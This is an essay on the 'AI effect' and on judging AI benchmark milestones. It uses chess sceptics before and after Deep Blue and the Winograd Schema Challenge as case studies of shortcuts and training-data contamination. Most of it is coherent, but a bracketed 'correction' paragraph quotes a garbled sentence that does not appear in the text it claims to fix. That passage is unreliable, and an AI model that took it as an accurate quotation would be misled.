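# Moving goalposts and the AI effect: judging reactions to AI benchmark milestones

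## The AI effect and what a test score is meant to show

Since the 1950s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have built programs that play checkers and chess, solve calculus problems, recognise speech and hold conversations. After many of these successes, people concluded that the task had never needed intelligence. The AI effect is this tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it.

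*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) notes that people assume a task takes intelligence while machines fail at it, then reclassify it as one that doesn't once a machine succeeds. If people always did this, "machines are not intelligent" would always be true, whatever machines could do, because any task a machine mastered would no longer count as requiring intelligence. But reclassifying a task can also be correct. Some tasks do need less intelligence than everyone thought, and it is hard to tell those cases from the others.

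Money can depend on whether a company is judged to have reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, agreed that an independent panel of experts must verify any announcement by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. The company's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard asks how such a panel would decide, given how often the standard has changed.

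### Where the idea comes from

Alan Turing described the mechanism before AI existed as a field. In the last section of his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, titled "Intelligence as an Emotional Concept", he wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if we see little plan behind it, we feel little temptation to imagine intelligence. So two people can disagree about whether the same object is intelligent because one of them has found out the rules it follows.

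The word "emotional" is misleading here. Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, explains that Turing calls a concept emotional when its application depends partly on the observer's reactions. Philosophers call such concepts response-dependent, and colour and beauty are the usual examples. People can still apply these concepts wrongly, because theorists count only the reactions of normal observers in normal conditions, and Turing himself wrote that the judgment also depends on the object's properties. Turing also used "emotional" disparagingly, for objections that come from an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have a rival. The two senses are easy to confuse, but someone with no pride at stake can still lose the impression of intelligence on learning how a thing works.

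In a 1952 discussion, Turing applied the same thought to brains. He remarked that if one can see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, one regards it as "unimaginative donkey-work" and no longer as thinking. This seems a serious problem for anyone who reclassifies a task merely because they now understand the machine, since by that reasoning a complete neuroscience would prove that people do not think. Having an explanation can't be enough to show that something isn't thinking, though the content of the explanation might be.

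[Correction to the paragraph above: the sentence beginning "This seems to me-less observers" is garbled. It should read: "This is a serious problem for anyone who reclassifies a task merely because they now understand the machine: by that reasoning a finished neuroscience would prove that people do not think."]

Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, made a similar point in talks. The programmer Joseph Weizenbaum relayed it in a 1962 magazine article, which *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) quotes at length. An observer who comes to understand a program feels "fooled a little" and pronounces its behaviour "merely mechanical". Weizenbaum derived a sour measure of success from this, the percentage of observers fooled multiplied by the time they take to catch on. He added that programs so tangled that their own programmers lose track of them have the highest IQs. By that measure, today's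 large neural networks should look very intelligent, since nobody can trace in detail how they reach an answer, yet many people dismiss them as statistics. Perhaps a rough idea of how a system works is enough to make it seem merely mechanical, or perhaps Turing's mechanism is only part of the cause.

The famous sayings came later, and their wording has changed over time. The quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, lists dated versions from 1971 on. In 1979 the historian Pamela McCorduck wrote of a "chorus of critics" who answered each success by saying that it wasn't thinking. The same year, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter printed the best-known version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", and credited it to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. But Tesler, in *CV*, a page on his website, gives his words from about 1970 as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't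 done yet". The misquotation is a joke about a research field, whereas Tesler was making a claim about how people use the word "intelligence", and he applied it to animals as well as machines.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", is usually credited with saying "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". The earliest attribution to him that O'Toole found dates from October 2011, after McCarthy's death, though similar anonymous sayings circulated in the early 1980s. The roboticist Rodney Brooks repeated Turing's point in 2002, complaining that people call a system "just computation" once they understand it.

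### Label, task and human pride

These sayings describe different events. The line credited to McCarthy is about a change of label, in which people stop calling technology "AI" once it works. So is McCorduck's "odd paradox", in which other fields absorb AI's successes and AI researchers are left with the unsolved problems. O'Toole gives the example of symbolic mathematics. Factoring polynomials and integrating formulas by machine were early goals of AI, and after great progress they became part of the study of algorithms. Labels also change for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Researchers avoided the term "AI" during the "AI winters", when confidence and funding fell, and today marketing departments apply it to almost anything.

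Deciding that a task no longer belongs to AI is different from deciding that it doesn't need intelligence. A university can move symbolic integration from one department to another without implying that a student who integrates by hand isn't thinking. Definitions of the AI effect blur this distinction, and some include a judgment about whether the machine used intelligence. *AI Evaluation* (2014) defines the effect as tasks no longer counting as AI problems once machines solve them "without full-fledged intelligence", which assumes that the doubters are right about how the machine did it. Gonçalves's definition leaves open whether they are right.

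People may also revise what they think makes humans special. Tesler explained his own saying this way, arguing that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence and so conclude that whatever a machine can do must not be intelligence. McCorduck likewise thought the definition of "thinking" was more social than scientific, and tied the dispute to intellectuals who based their identity on their intelligence. Yet a person can accept that a machine shows intelligence and decide that something else, such as having a body, makes humans special. Judging a benchmark depends on the claim about the task rather than the claim about human distinctiveness.

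### The ELIZA effect

People also err in the opposite direction. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) defines the ELIZA effect as the inclination to attribute human characteristics such as intelligence or consciousness to a system that mimics people just well enough. The effect is named after ELIZA, a program that Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. In its best-known setting, ELIZA played a psychotherapist, inserting words from the user's message into ready-made questions such as "Do you enjoy being X?" or falling back on a stock phrase like "Please go on." These replies were convincing largely because a therapist can ask about anything without seeming ignorant. Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human.

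Shrager argues that these users' reactions were normal. ELIZA had no way to assign meaning to a conversation, so they supplied the meaning themselves, as people do whenever they half follow what someone is telling them.

Weizenbaum's 1966 paper, *ELIZA*, opens with the maxim that "to explain is to explain away". It describes an observer who learns how a program works, thinks "I could have written that", and moves the program from the shelf for intelligent things to the shelf for curios. Weizenbaum wanted people to reclassify ELIZA, his own program, in the same way. In this early and well-documented case, the reclassification was correct, because users had credited ELIZA with understanding and his explanation showed that no part of it understood anything.

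Gonçalves calls the AI effect the "conceptual dual" of the ELIZA effect. An observer who doesn't know how a system works sees a mind in it and stops seeing one after learning this, but neither reaction tests the system.

### Constructs and their names

Educational testing has terms for what a proper test needs. Suppose a pupil correctly answers all twenty short problems on a school test titled "Mathematical Reasoning", but the wording of each problem gives away the operation, with "altogether" meaning add and "left" meaning subtract.

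The construct is the ability that the test's designers want to measure, here mathematical reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that ability. The teacher can collect such evidence by adding a new problem, such as "Anna gave away 3 apples and has 5 left. How many did she start with?" A pupil who reasons will answer 8, while one who subtracts on seeing "left" will answer 2. If the pupil does much worse on problems like this one, the twenty correct answers measured skill at matching keywords to operations rather than mathematical reasoning.

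Construct inflation means giving a test, or a result on it, a name that claims a broader ability than the test measures. "One-step problems with cue words" would have been an accurate title. Inflation can lead to the AI effect. Somebody names a narrow test after a broad ability, a machine passes, and critics who can see that the machine lacks the broad ability correct the mistake by rejecting the name. The situation would be different if the pupil also solved the reworded problems and the teacher then announced that real reasoning means writing proofs. She might be right, but she would need to argue for it.

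AI researchers have long known the temptation. Proudfoot recalls Drew McDermott's 1976 phrase "wishful mnemonics" for mental words that programmers attach to ordinary pieces of machinery. Turing's design for a learning machine had a "pain" signal that only canceled a tentative entry in the machine's table of instructions. Turing used the word tongue-in-cheek, but a reader who saw only the word could easily think the machine suffered.

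The same worry applies to current benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) object that people treat scores on "intelligence" benchmarks as signs of an underlying trait and rarely ask what the benchmarks measure. They compared language models' scores on ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles with their scores on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference, and found that models that scored higher on one did not reliably score higher on the other. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people may prefer an answer for its tone or layout, so even a good test of reasoning could rank models differently from LMArena.

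They propose replacing intelligence as the construct with generality (expected performance across a wide range of tasks), and also measuring how success declines as tasks get harder. Two systems can have the same average even if one fails on trivial tasks and the other fails only on the hardest, so even someone who wants to keep the word "intelligence" has good reason to distrust a single number.

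### What a pass or a fail proves

A test is sufficient if people take passing it as proof of the ability being tested. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator questions a hidden player. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* states the strong claim behind the game, which is that if the interrogator can't tell the computer from a person, we have no good reason to deny that it was thinking. Failing such a test doesn't prove that the ability is missing, since a machine might think and still give itself away by doing long division instantly.

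Failing a necessary test shows that the ability is missing, but passing doesn't show that it is present. A child who can't count can't yet reason about numbers, but a child who can count to twenty may not be able to either. Most real tests are neither sufficient nor necessary, only indicators. Passing one makes the ability more likely, by an amount that depends on how easily something without the ability could also pass, which can differ between people and machines. Someone who multiplies six-digit numbers in their head probably has an excellent memory and years of practice, but a pocket calculator can do the same multiplication with neither.

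Many accusations of bad faith depend on whether the person accused proposed a necessary test or a sufficient one. Someone who said in advance that "no machine is intelligent unless it can hold a conversation" proposed a necessary test, and can later add "but conversation isn't enough" without changing position. If they instead said that "any machine that can hold a conversation is intelligent", the test was sufficient, and they must either accept that a machine that passes is intelligent or explain what was wrong with the original claim.

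Moving the goalposts means changing the criterion for success after seeing the result, whether that makes it harder or easier for the machine to meet. Gonçalves's history of the Turing test shows how a criterion can become easier. On his reading, Turing wanted a machine that learned to converse and ruled out machines engineered specifically to pass. Weizenbaum later described his experiment with a scripted program as a "striking form of Turing's test", and from the early 1990s an annual prize in Turing's name attracted scripted chatbots. Anyone who announced that such a chatbot had met Turing's standard would have been lowering that standard. The field has a long record of premature confidence. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes repeated cycles of optimism and disappointment since the 1950s and blames them partly on how little we understand intelligence.

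Someone who hears "that was never real intelligence" after a milestone can first check what people said about the task before a machine could do it. Two of Turing's critics, Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi, had dismissed chess as rule-bound by 1949, so some doubts are older than the successes they seem to explain away. The next questions are how the machine passed, whether it used the ability the test's designers had in mind, and whether a person who performed the same way would get the credit. If the critics offer a new test, the question is whether it measures the construct better or is only harder. It also matters how far the result should change anyone's beliefs. Motives come last, because a proud or frightened critic can still be right. A company that announces general intelligence should answer the same questions and show whether it fixed its criteria in advance. All of these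 questions apply to the mathematical results of 2025 and 2026.

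## Finding out what was said before the milestone, with chess as the case

To check whether someone has moved the goalposts, you need two statements by that person, one from before the result and one from after it. Chess is a good case to learn on because people argued for half a century about what machine chess would mean before a machine beat the world champion, and several of them lived to comment on the result. That match took place in May 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov over six games.

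The record for each person should include the date, their exact words, whether they took chess to be a sufficient test, a necessary one or only an indicator, and what they said once machines played well. The quotation should come from the original text where possible, since claims tend to become more definite with each retelling.

It also helps to separate forecasts from criteria. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) recalls telling his students, after Kasparov won an earlier match in February 1996, that computers were many years away from challenging the best players. He was proved wrong within fifteen months. But he had predicted when a machine would win, not what winning would prove, so he could call the winner unintelligent without contradicting himself.

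### Turing and his critics

According to Gonçalves in *Can machines think?*, Turing used chess to illustrate machine intelligence from 1941 onwards, beginning during his wartime service. His 1948 report ends with a test in which a person plays chess against either a weak human player or a "paper machine", a set of written rules that somebody works through by hand. The person tries to tell which it is, so a machine could pass by playing poor chess. In the same report Turing wrote that learning languages would be the most impressive field to try, "since it is the most human of these activities", but that it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and moving about, which made chess the more practical choice.

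In 1950 Turing switched from chess to conversation, though he ended the paper by recommending that researchers try both chess and teaching a machine English. He returned to chess in 1952 and 1953. No machine could play chess at any serious level when he changed tests, so he can't have been reacting to a machine's success. He treated chess as a place to start and never made winning at it the goal.

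Gonçalves attributes the switch to Jefferson and Polanyi, who he says had already dismissed chess as rule-bound in 1949, but the primary texts support only a weaker claim. If Gonçalves is right, the dismissal came nearly fifty years before Deep Blue's 1997 win, which would greatly help anyone defending the people who repeated it that year.

Jefferson, a neurosurgeon, gave his lecture *The mind of mechanical man* at the Royal College of Surgeons on 9 June 1949. He would not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. This is a necessary condition, and a severe one, but it concerns poetry, music and feeling rather than chess.

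Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, debated with Turing at a seminar in Manchester that October. The surviving notes, *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, never mention chess. In them, Polanyi says that a machine is "fully specifiable, while a mind is not", and Turing replies that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. Polanyi's remark about chess comes from a book he published in 1958, where he wrote that a machine can play "a routine game of chess" automatically, and can perform any art to the extent that someone can specify its rules. Gonçalves infers from the two texts that Polanyi had made the same point to Turing in 1949.

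Polanyi may well have dismissed chess at the seminar, since the notes are only a rough draft and his 1958 passage mentions the seminar just before it turns to chess. But this is an inference, and the claim that both men had dismissed chess by 1949 is too strong. The safe date for Polanyi is 1958, and Jefferson shouldn't be on the list.

The later date changes little for the argument about Deep Blue. Polanyi had said in print 39 years before the match that a machine could play chess because chess has rules, and he drew no conclusion about minds from it. His word "routine" leaves open what he would have thought of a program that played like a champion. Since neither he nor Jefferson ever set chess as the goal, neither could have moved the goalposts when a machine reached it.

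### What Newell, Shaw and Simon expected

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon made the grandest claim for chess in their 1958 paper about their own chess program, *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity*. They wrote that anyone who could devise a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Even with the hedge "would seem", this comes close to calling chess a sufficient test. Accounts of what sceptics used to believe may quote this sentence, but Newell, Shaw and Simon were among AI's most confident supporters. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*.

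Judging whether Simon kept to the claim requires knowing roughly how chess programs choose a move. A typical position has about 40 legal moves. A program can try each move, then each reply, and so on to some depth, and score the resulting positions based on factors such as the pieces left and the safety of the king. It then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. Looking two moves ahead for each side means examining 40⁴, or about 2.6 million, sequences, and looking three moves ahead means examining about 4 billion.

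Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted their program to consider only a few promising moves, as people do. Deep Blue relied much more on speed, an approach people call "brute force". McDermott says it examined 200 million sequences a second. At that rate it would need about twenty seconds to get through 4 billion sequences, and it could skip many of them.

Simon commented in February 1996, after Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov but lost their first match. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a reprinted New York Times report, says he admitted that his forecast was wrong and that he hadn't understood that computers would draw level with people through brute force. He still said, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking", because besides calculating, it recognised and discarded useless possibilities, as a human player does.

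Simon was consistent on the main point, since he had said that good chess would be a sign of thought and he accepted the sign when it came. He said less about the rest of the 1958 sentence. A machine that succeeded mostly by a method people don't use could hardly take anyone to the core of human intellectual endeavour, and in 1996 he claimed only that it thought, in one of several possible ways. If anything, he was being lenient, because he called the machine a thinker on the grounds of its selectivity, which by his own account wasn't the main reason it succeeded.

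### Dreyfus and the prediction he didn't make

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is the sceptic people most often say chess proved wrong. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he mocked Simon's forecast, pointing out that no program could yet play even amateur chess and that a ten-year-old had beaten one. Two years later Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack, an MIT program. The story spread that he had lost to a computer after saying computers would never play decent chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, and the paper's wording supports him.

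Dreyfus is still open to some criticism, though. He argued that good players use a sense of the whole position to "zero in" on the part of the board that matters, and only then count out particular moves, whereas programs could only count. Anyone reading this in 1965 would have concluded that counting wouldn't take a machine very far, but a machine that relied on it eventually beat the world champion. But his main target was the attempt to program human selectivity, which did badly in chess and which the successful programs largely gave up. In 1996 Simon conceded a good part of what Dreyfus had said about the early programs.

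After the 1997 match, Dreyfus argued in a debate with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that brute force works in chess because the rules determine in advance what is relevant, and that nothing does this in everyday life. He had already separated formal games from activities in which no rules determine what matters in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He never offered chess as the test of intelligence, and his view of what intelligence requires didn't change, but he underestimated how far calculation alone could go.

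### Hofstadter's change of mind

Douglas Hofstadter both set the goal and moved it. His 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* lists questions about AI with his speculative answers. One question is whether there will be chess programs that can beat anyone. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes his answer, which is no. He speculated that programs that can beat anyone will be "programs of general intelligence", and that one of them might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

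He labelled this a speculation, but it implies that any program able to beat everyone at chess has general intelligence, which makes beating everyone a sufficient test. Deep Blue was plainly becoming a counterexample, since all it could do was produce the next move. Davis, a computer scientist writing between the two matches, points out that it couldn't answer questions as simple as "What is checkmate?" or whether a bishop on a black square could ever get to a white one.

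Faced with such a program, Hofstadter could either call it generally intelligent, which nobody could seriously believe, or give up the link between chess and general intelligence. He chose the second. "I used to think chess required thought", he says in The Spokesman-Review. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He said this in February 1996, before Deep Blue had won a match, and attributed his change of mind to the progress of the previous decade.

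This is an example of the AI effect in one person, with both statements on record and the speaker himself pointing out the change. The change also looks like a sensible response to the evidence, at least in part, because Deep Blue showed that excellent chess doesn't require general intelligence. "Chess doesn't require thought" is a stronger claim, because it also requires deciding that Deep Blue's searching wasn't a kind of thought.

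Hofstadter supported that step by saying that you can bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". A year later, McDermott used the same comparison to argue the opposite. He said that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter likens thinking to the flapping, while McDermott likens it to the flying. The comparison can't settle their disagreement, which is about whether "thinking" names a particular process or whatever gets the result.

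In 1996 Hofstadter said that chess lacked the "deep emotional qualities" of music and literature. He had already linked music to emotion in his 1979 list, which asks whether a program will ever write beautiful music. His answer was yes, but not soon, because the program would first need emotions as complex as ours. The requirement for music was therefore at least sixteen years old, not a new one added after computers got better at chess. He had changed his view of chess, which the 1979 book had treated as a creative activity comparable to music.

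His later remarks are misleading on their own. In a 2013 profile, excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he says "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" because he thinks its success teaches us nothing about how people play. He may always have wanted that kind of insight from AI research, but someone who read only the profile would conclude that he had never staked anything on the result.

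Davis offers a partial defence of the 1979 view. He accepts that events had "thoroughly disproved" the prediction, but thinks Hofstadter was right about something deeper, the power to step outside a game and think about it. In his view, Kasparov used this power to win in 1996 by finding and exploiting Deep Blue's weaknesses. Davis adds that even if a later program defeated this ability, the essential point would remain. He deserves credit for saying so before the second match. But if a defeat in 1997 wouldn't have counted against the deeper claim, the 1996 victory can't count for much in its favour, though Davis says it proves the claim.

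### McCarthy's complaint about brute force

John McCarthy's best-known remarks about Deep Blue came out a month after it won, so they are easy to mistake for a change of mind. In McCarthy (1997), *AI as Sport*, a book review in Science, he recalled that in 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the Drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists used to work out general principles of heredity. McCarthy complained that computer chess had developed as if the geneticists had put their efforts into breeding flies for racing. There would have been some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

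McCarthy had said much the same eight years earlier. In a May 1989 draft, he noted that Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, had just beaten its first grandmaster, with "millions of times the amount of computation the grandmaster did" (McCarthy, 1989). He also complained that chess programming had become a sport and a business.

In his complaint, McCarthy listed three things human players do that he thought programs would need for harder problems. People look only at promising moves. They reject moves that resemble ones that failed in parallel positions. They divide the board into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, think about these somewhat separately, and then consider how they interact. Early programs did the first two, but later ones dropped both. To illustrate the third, McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. He thought people would play almost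 as well as usual, while programs that treated the position as a whole would have too many moves to search deeply.

This is a little awkward for Simon, who had called Deep Blue a thinker because it discarded useless possibilities. The two descriptions are more compatible than they seem, because a chess program can discard possibilities in two ways. Once it has found a reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies without changing its final choice. It can also reject a move in advance because the move looks unpromising, which takes something more like judgement and sometimes throws away the best move. McCarthy says that programmers abandoned this second method around 1969 because the programs played better without it. He adds in a footnote that he had since learned that Deep Blue did use it to some extent, deep in its search. So Simon wasn't entirely wrong about Deep Blue, though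 he probably made too much of this part of its search.

McCarthy's position stayed the same. It bothered him that the winning programs had taught researchers so little about intelligence, but he never said that chess had turned out not to need it. His earlier record on chess includes another claim about timing. In 1968 he bet the chess master David Levy that a computer would beat Levy within ten years, and he lost.

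In his review he does propose a new contest, in which programs would play under severe limits on computation, perhaps one second a move on identical machines. The proposal follows directly from an objection he had been making since at least 1989, which makes it less suspicious than a new test proposed right after the old one was passed would normally be.

One could object that 1989 itself came just after a milestone, the win against a grandmaster. Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that AI researchers had been losing interest in chess since the 1970s, when brute-force programs began to dominate. That suggests the complaint was present in the field before the win, but it doesn't show when McCarthy formed his own opinion. Using it to date his opinion would mistake the field's view for one person's, which is the most common error in this subject.

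### The composite sceptic

The error is easiest to see with the entries next to each other.

| Person | Recorded view | Passing would be | After Deep Blue's success at chess | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1948: chess is a convenient start | An indicator | Died 1954 | Never set the goal |
| Jefferson | 1949: a machine must write a sonnet from felt emotion | Not about chess | Died 1961 | Never set the goal |
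| Polanyi | 1958: machines can play routine chess, which has specifiable rules | No evidence of a mind | Died 1976 | Never set the goal |
| Simon | 1958: success would reach the core of human intellect | Close to sufficient | 1996: Deep Blue thinks | Held steady |
| Dreyfus | 1965: programs play badly and can't zero in | Not offered as a test | 1997: brute force works where rules fix what is relevant | Never set the goal |
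| Hofstadter | 1979: a program that beats anyone will be generally intelligent | Sufficient | 1996: chess doesn't require thought | Moved |
| McCarthy | 1989: too much computation, too little science | Not offered as a test | 1997: the same | Held steady |

Simon, who helped write the 1958 claim about the core of human intellectual endeavour, never backed down from it. The philosopher John Searle later said in The Spokesman-Review that building machines that beat us at chess is "no more important" than building calculators that beat us at adding. He had argued since 1980 that running a program can't by itself produce a mind, whatever the program does. Reading the two statements together as an embarrassing climbdown creates a composite sceptic, someone put together from one person's old criterion and another person's later dismissal.

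The word "we" is often enough to make it seem that everybody held a belief and then abandoned it, when only some people had held it. In Time's *How Hard Is Chess*, the computer scientist David Gelernter wrote that machines can do all sorts of things "that we thought could be done only by minds". He compared chess with arithmetic, which people concluded could be done without a mind once calculators arrived. Hofstadter had certainly held something like the earlier belief about chess, but Polanyi hadn't.

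A composite can appear even if every quotation is accurate and nobody is trying to mislead. Suppose that in 1960 ten researchers write that champion-level chess would prove intelligence. Ten others disagree but don't bother to publish, since no machine can play well yet. In 1997 the first ten declare the machine intelligent, and journalists interview the second ten for another view. To anyone comparing newspapers from 1960 and 1997, expert opinion will seem to have shifted towards dismissal, though none of the twenty has changed their mind. I expect this is common.

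 Sceptics have little reason to write about a success that hasn't happened yet.

The same mistake can make AI's supporters look inconsistent. Simon said that Deep Blue was thinking, while Murray Campbell, one of the IBM scientists who built it, said there was "no psychology at work" in it, as quoted in Humanist's *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*. Someone who attributed both remarks to "AI researchers" could accuse the field of claiming that Deep Blue had a mind and then denying it.

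### What is left of the AI effect

Hofstadter is the one clear case remaining, and one is enough to show that the effect is real. For many other people, we can't tell from the record whether they changed their standards. After the 1997 match, a Washington Examiner columnist wrote that brute-force calculation "is not artificial intelligence", a term he reserved for attempts to make machines imitate human thinking. Without an earlier statement from him, the right verdict is "unknown", because he may have changed his definition or may always have used the term that way.

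It is worth looking for an earlier statement even when someone seems obviously to have moved the goalposts. In 1998 the logician Selmer Bringsjord published an article called "Chess Is Too Easy", a title that sounds very much like moving the goalposts. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, his view is that computers may one day beat grandmasters regularly but will never be the intellectual equals of the people who made them. But Bringsjord had argued along these lines in his 1992 book *What Robots Can and Can't Be*, five years before Kasparov lost.

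A defender of the AI effect might reply that McCorduck wrote of a chorus of critics, and that general opinion can change even if no prominent critic does. The defender is probably right about chess, since it's hard to believe that as many people would take a chess program as a sign of intelligence today as would have in 1950. But a few quotations from famous professors can't show this. It would require asking comparable groups of people the same question before and after the milestone.

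Consistency also doesn't make someone right. Searle was as consistent as anybody, yet one of his arguments was that chess is mathematically trivial, because both players can see everything and every position has an optimal move. That is true in principle, but neither Deep Blue nor Kasparov could calculate the game to its end, so it doesn't explain how either of them played well. Hofstadter changed his mind and was at least half right to do so. Old statements can't settle whether Deep Blue's success should have counted for less, because that depends on what the machine was doing when it won.

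## Finding out how the machine passed, with the Winograd Schema Challenge as the case

Deep Blue's engineers wrote its search themselves, so they could explain how it won. Language models are harder to check. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, but nobody writes down a method, so researchers mostly have to infer how a model works from which questions it gets right and wrong. They should look for shortcuts, which are ways of passing a test without using the ability it was meant to measure. Evidence of a shortcut is the best reason to decide that a test didn't measure intelligence after all.

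Such evidence comes in several forms. The questions may contain statistical cues that give away the answer, like "altogether" and "left" in the school test described earlier. The training data may include the questions, so the model can recall the answers. The program may use a method that works on only one format of question. Or it may fail on slightly altered questions that people find just as easy. Researchers have found some evidence of each in the Winograd Schema Challenge, even though its designers tried to prevent such tricks.

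### A test designed to resist tricks

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a better test than Turing's. In its best-known question, a program reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large" and has to say what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if "large" is changed to "small". A Winograd schema is a pair of nearly identical sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. The name comes from Terry Winograd, who used a similar pair in his 1972 thesis.

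Pairing the sentences blocks many tricks. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun will get one twin right and the other wrong, because the nearest noun is the same in both but the answer isn't. So will a program using any other trick that ignores the changed word. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, explain that Levesque also excluded pairs in which the changed word itself gives the answer away. In one rejected pair, women stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", and pills can't be pregnant. In another, a racing car passed a school bus because it was going so "fast" or "slow", and "racecar" often appears near "fast" in ordinary text. Without such clues, it seemed a program would have to know that things don't fit into containers smaller than themselves.

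Some researchers doubted this from the start. In February 2011 Hofstadter emailed Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, and predicted that "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" would beat the challenge "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Hofstadter had changed his mind about chess as the machines improved, but he put this objection in writing years before any program did well. That April another researcher, Ed Hovy, said that a smart graduate student could probably work out how to solve the challenge. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

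### From guessing to 90%

The only competition, held in 2016, tested six programs on 60 pronoun questions from published texts, and the best scored 58%. Most of the others contained only the knowledge needed for published examples and did no better than chance on new ones. A later program also relied on work done by hand. It solved 84.2% of the schemas when people prepared the sentences and supplied the background knowledge, but fewer than half when software prepared the sentences.

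Language models made rapid progress after that. A language model estimates how probable a text is, so a researcher can replace "it" with "the trophy", then with "the suitcase", and take the more probable sentence as the model's answer. In May 2019 Kocijan's team reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, using a model with extra training on pronoun questions. By November a team led by Keisuke Sakaguchi had reached 90.1%. People had scored 92.1% on a subset of the same sentences.

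### How much the flaws explain

In 2018, the year before these high scores, a team led by Paul Trichelair found that word associations give away the answers to 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs far more often than trees. These sentences made little difference to the score of the model behind the 90% result. When Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) retrained it in *Back to Square One*, it scored 89.71% with the 37 sentences included and 89.45% without them.

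Their other tests weakened the result more. When they gave credit for a pair only if the model got both twins right, its score fell to 79.41%, where guessing would get 25%. The test had 136 pairs, or 272 sentences, and the figures imply that the model got 28 sentences wrong and failed 28 pairs. Each failed pair therefore contained exactly one mistake, and since the twins have opposite answers, the model must have given the same answer to both. In about a fifth of the pairs, then, changing a word such as "large" to "small" did not change the model's answer, and ordinary scoring still gave it half marks for each of these pairs.

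They also deleted the two nouns from each sentence, leaving strings such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". A person could only guess the answer, but the model still got 40.35% of pairs right, so something in the remaining words was helping it. It may have remembered the trophy sentence, which is famous, from the many web pages it was trained on.

A score of 40% is well above 25% but far below 79%, so these cues probably explain only part of the model's success. Elazar and colleagues go further and conclude that every model they considered performs at chance. They base this on a separate experiment using models that had not been trained on the task. None of these models beat chance on WinoGrande, a newer dataset, but the best got 57.61% of pairs right on the original schemas. Elazar and colleagues set the second result aside because the original schemas contain cues. That seems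 too quick, since the cues they measured produce a much lower score.

Memorisation is a more general problem for a public test. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reports that RedPajama, an open collection of training text, contains 58.2% of the original schemas. Researchers have documented such contamination across widely used benchmarks, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Finding a question in the training data shows that a model could have memorised the answer, but another test is needed to show that it did.

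### WinoGrande and its rewordings

Sakaguchi's team had built WinoGrande to remove these flaws. Paid online workers wrote about 44,000 sentences with a blank in place of the pronoun. In one, a door opens louder than a window because the blank "had less grease on its hinges". The team then trained many simple classifiers on numerical summaries of the sentences and repeatedly threw out sentences that more than three-quarters of the classifiers got right, because a sentence that such simple programs could solve probably contained a cue. This left 12,282 sentences.

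The filter helped somewhat. With the nouns deleted, the model that Elazar and colleagues tested got 31.05% of WinoGrande pairs right, much closer to chance than on the original. But the filter often removed only one sentence of a pair. Kocijan and colleagues found that more than half of the remaining sentences had lost their counterpart, which helped rule out simpler shortcuts. Some were also badly written, such as one that mentions "square tablecloths" and then asks whether the tables or the tablecloths were square.

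Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025), in *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, translated the 1,767 test sentences and found 89 that were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. They also saw that translation can easily introduce a new cue. A machine translation of a sentence about beans and meat used a singular verb, so grammar alone ruled out the beans.

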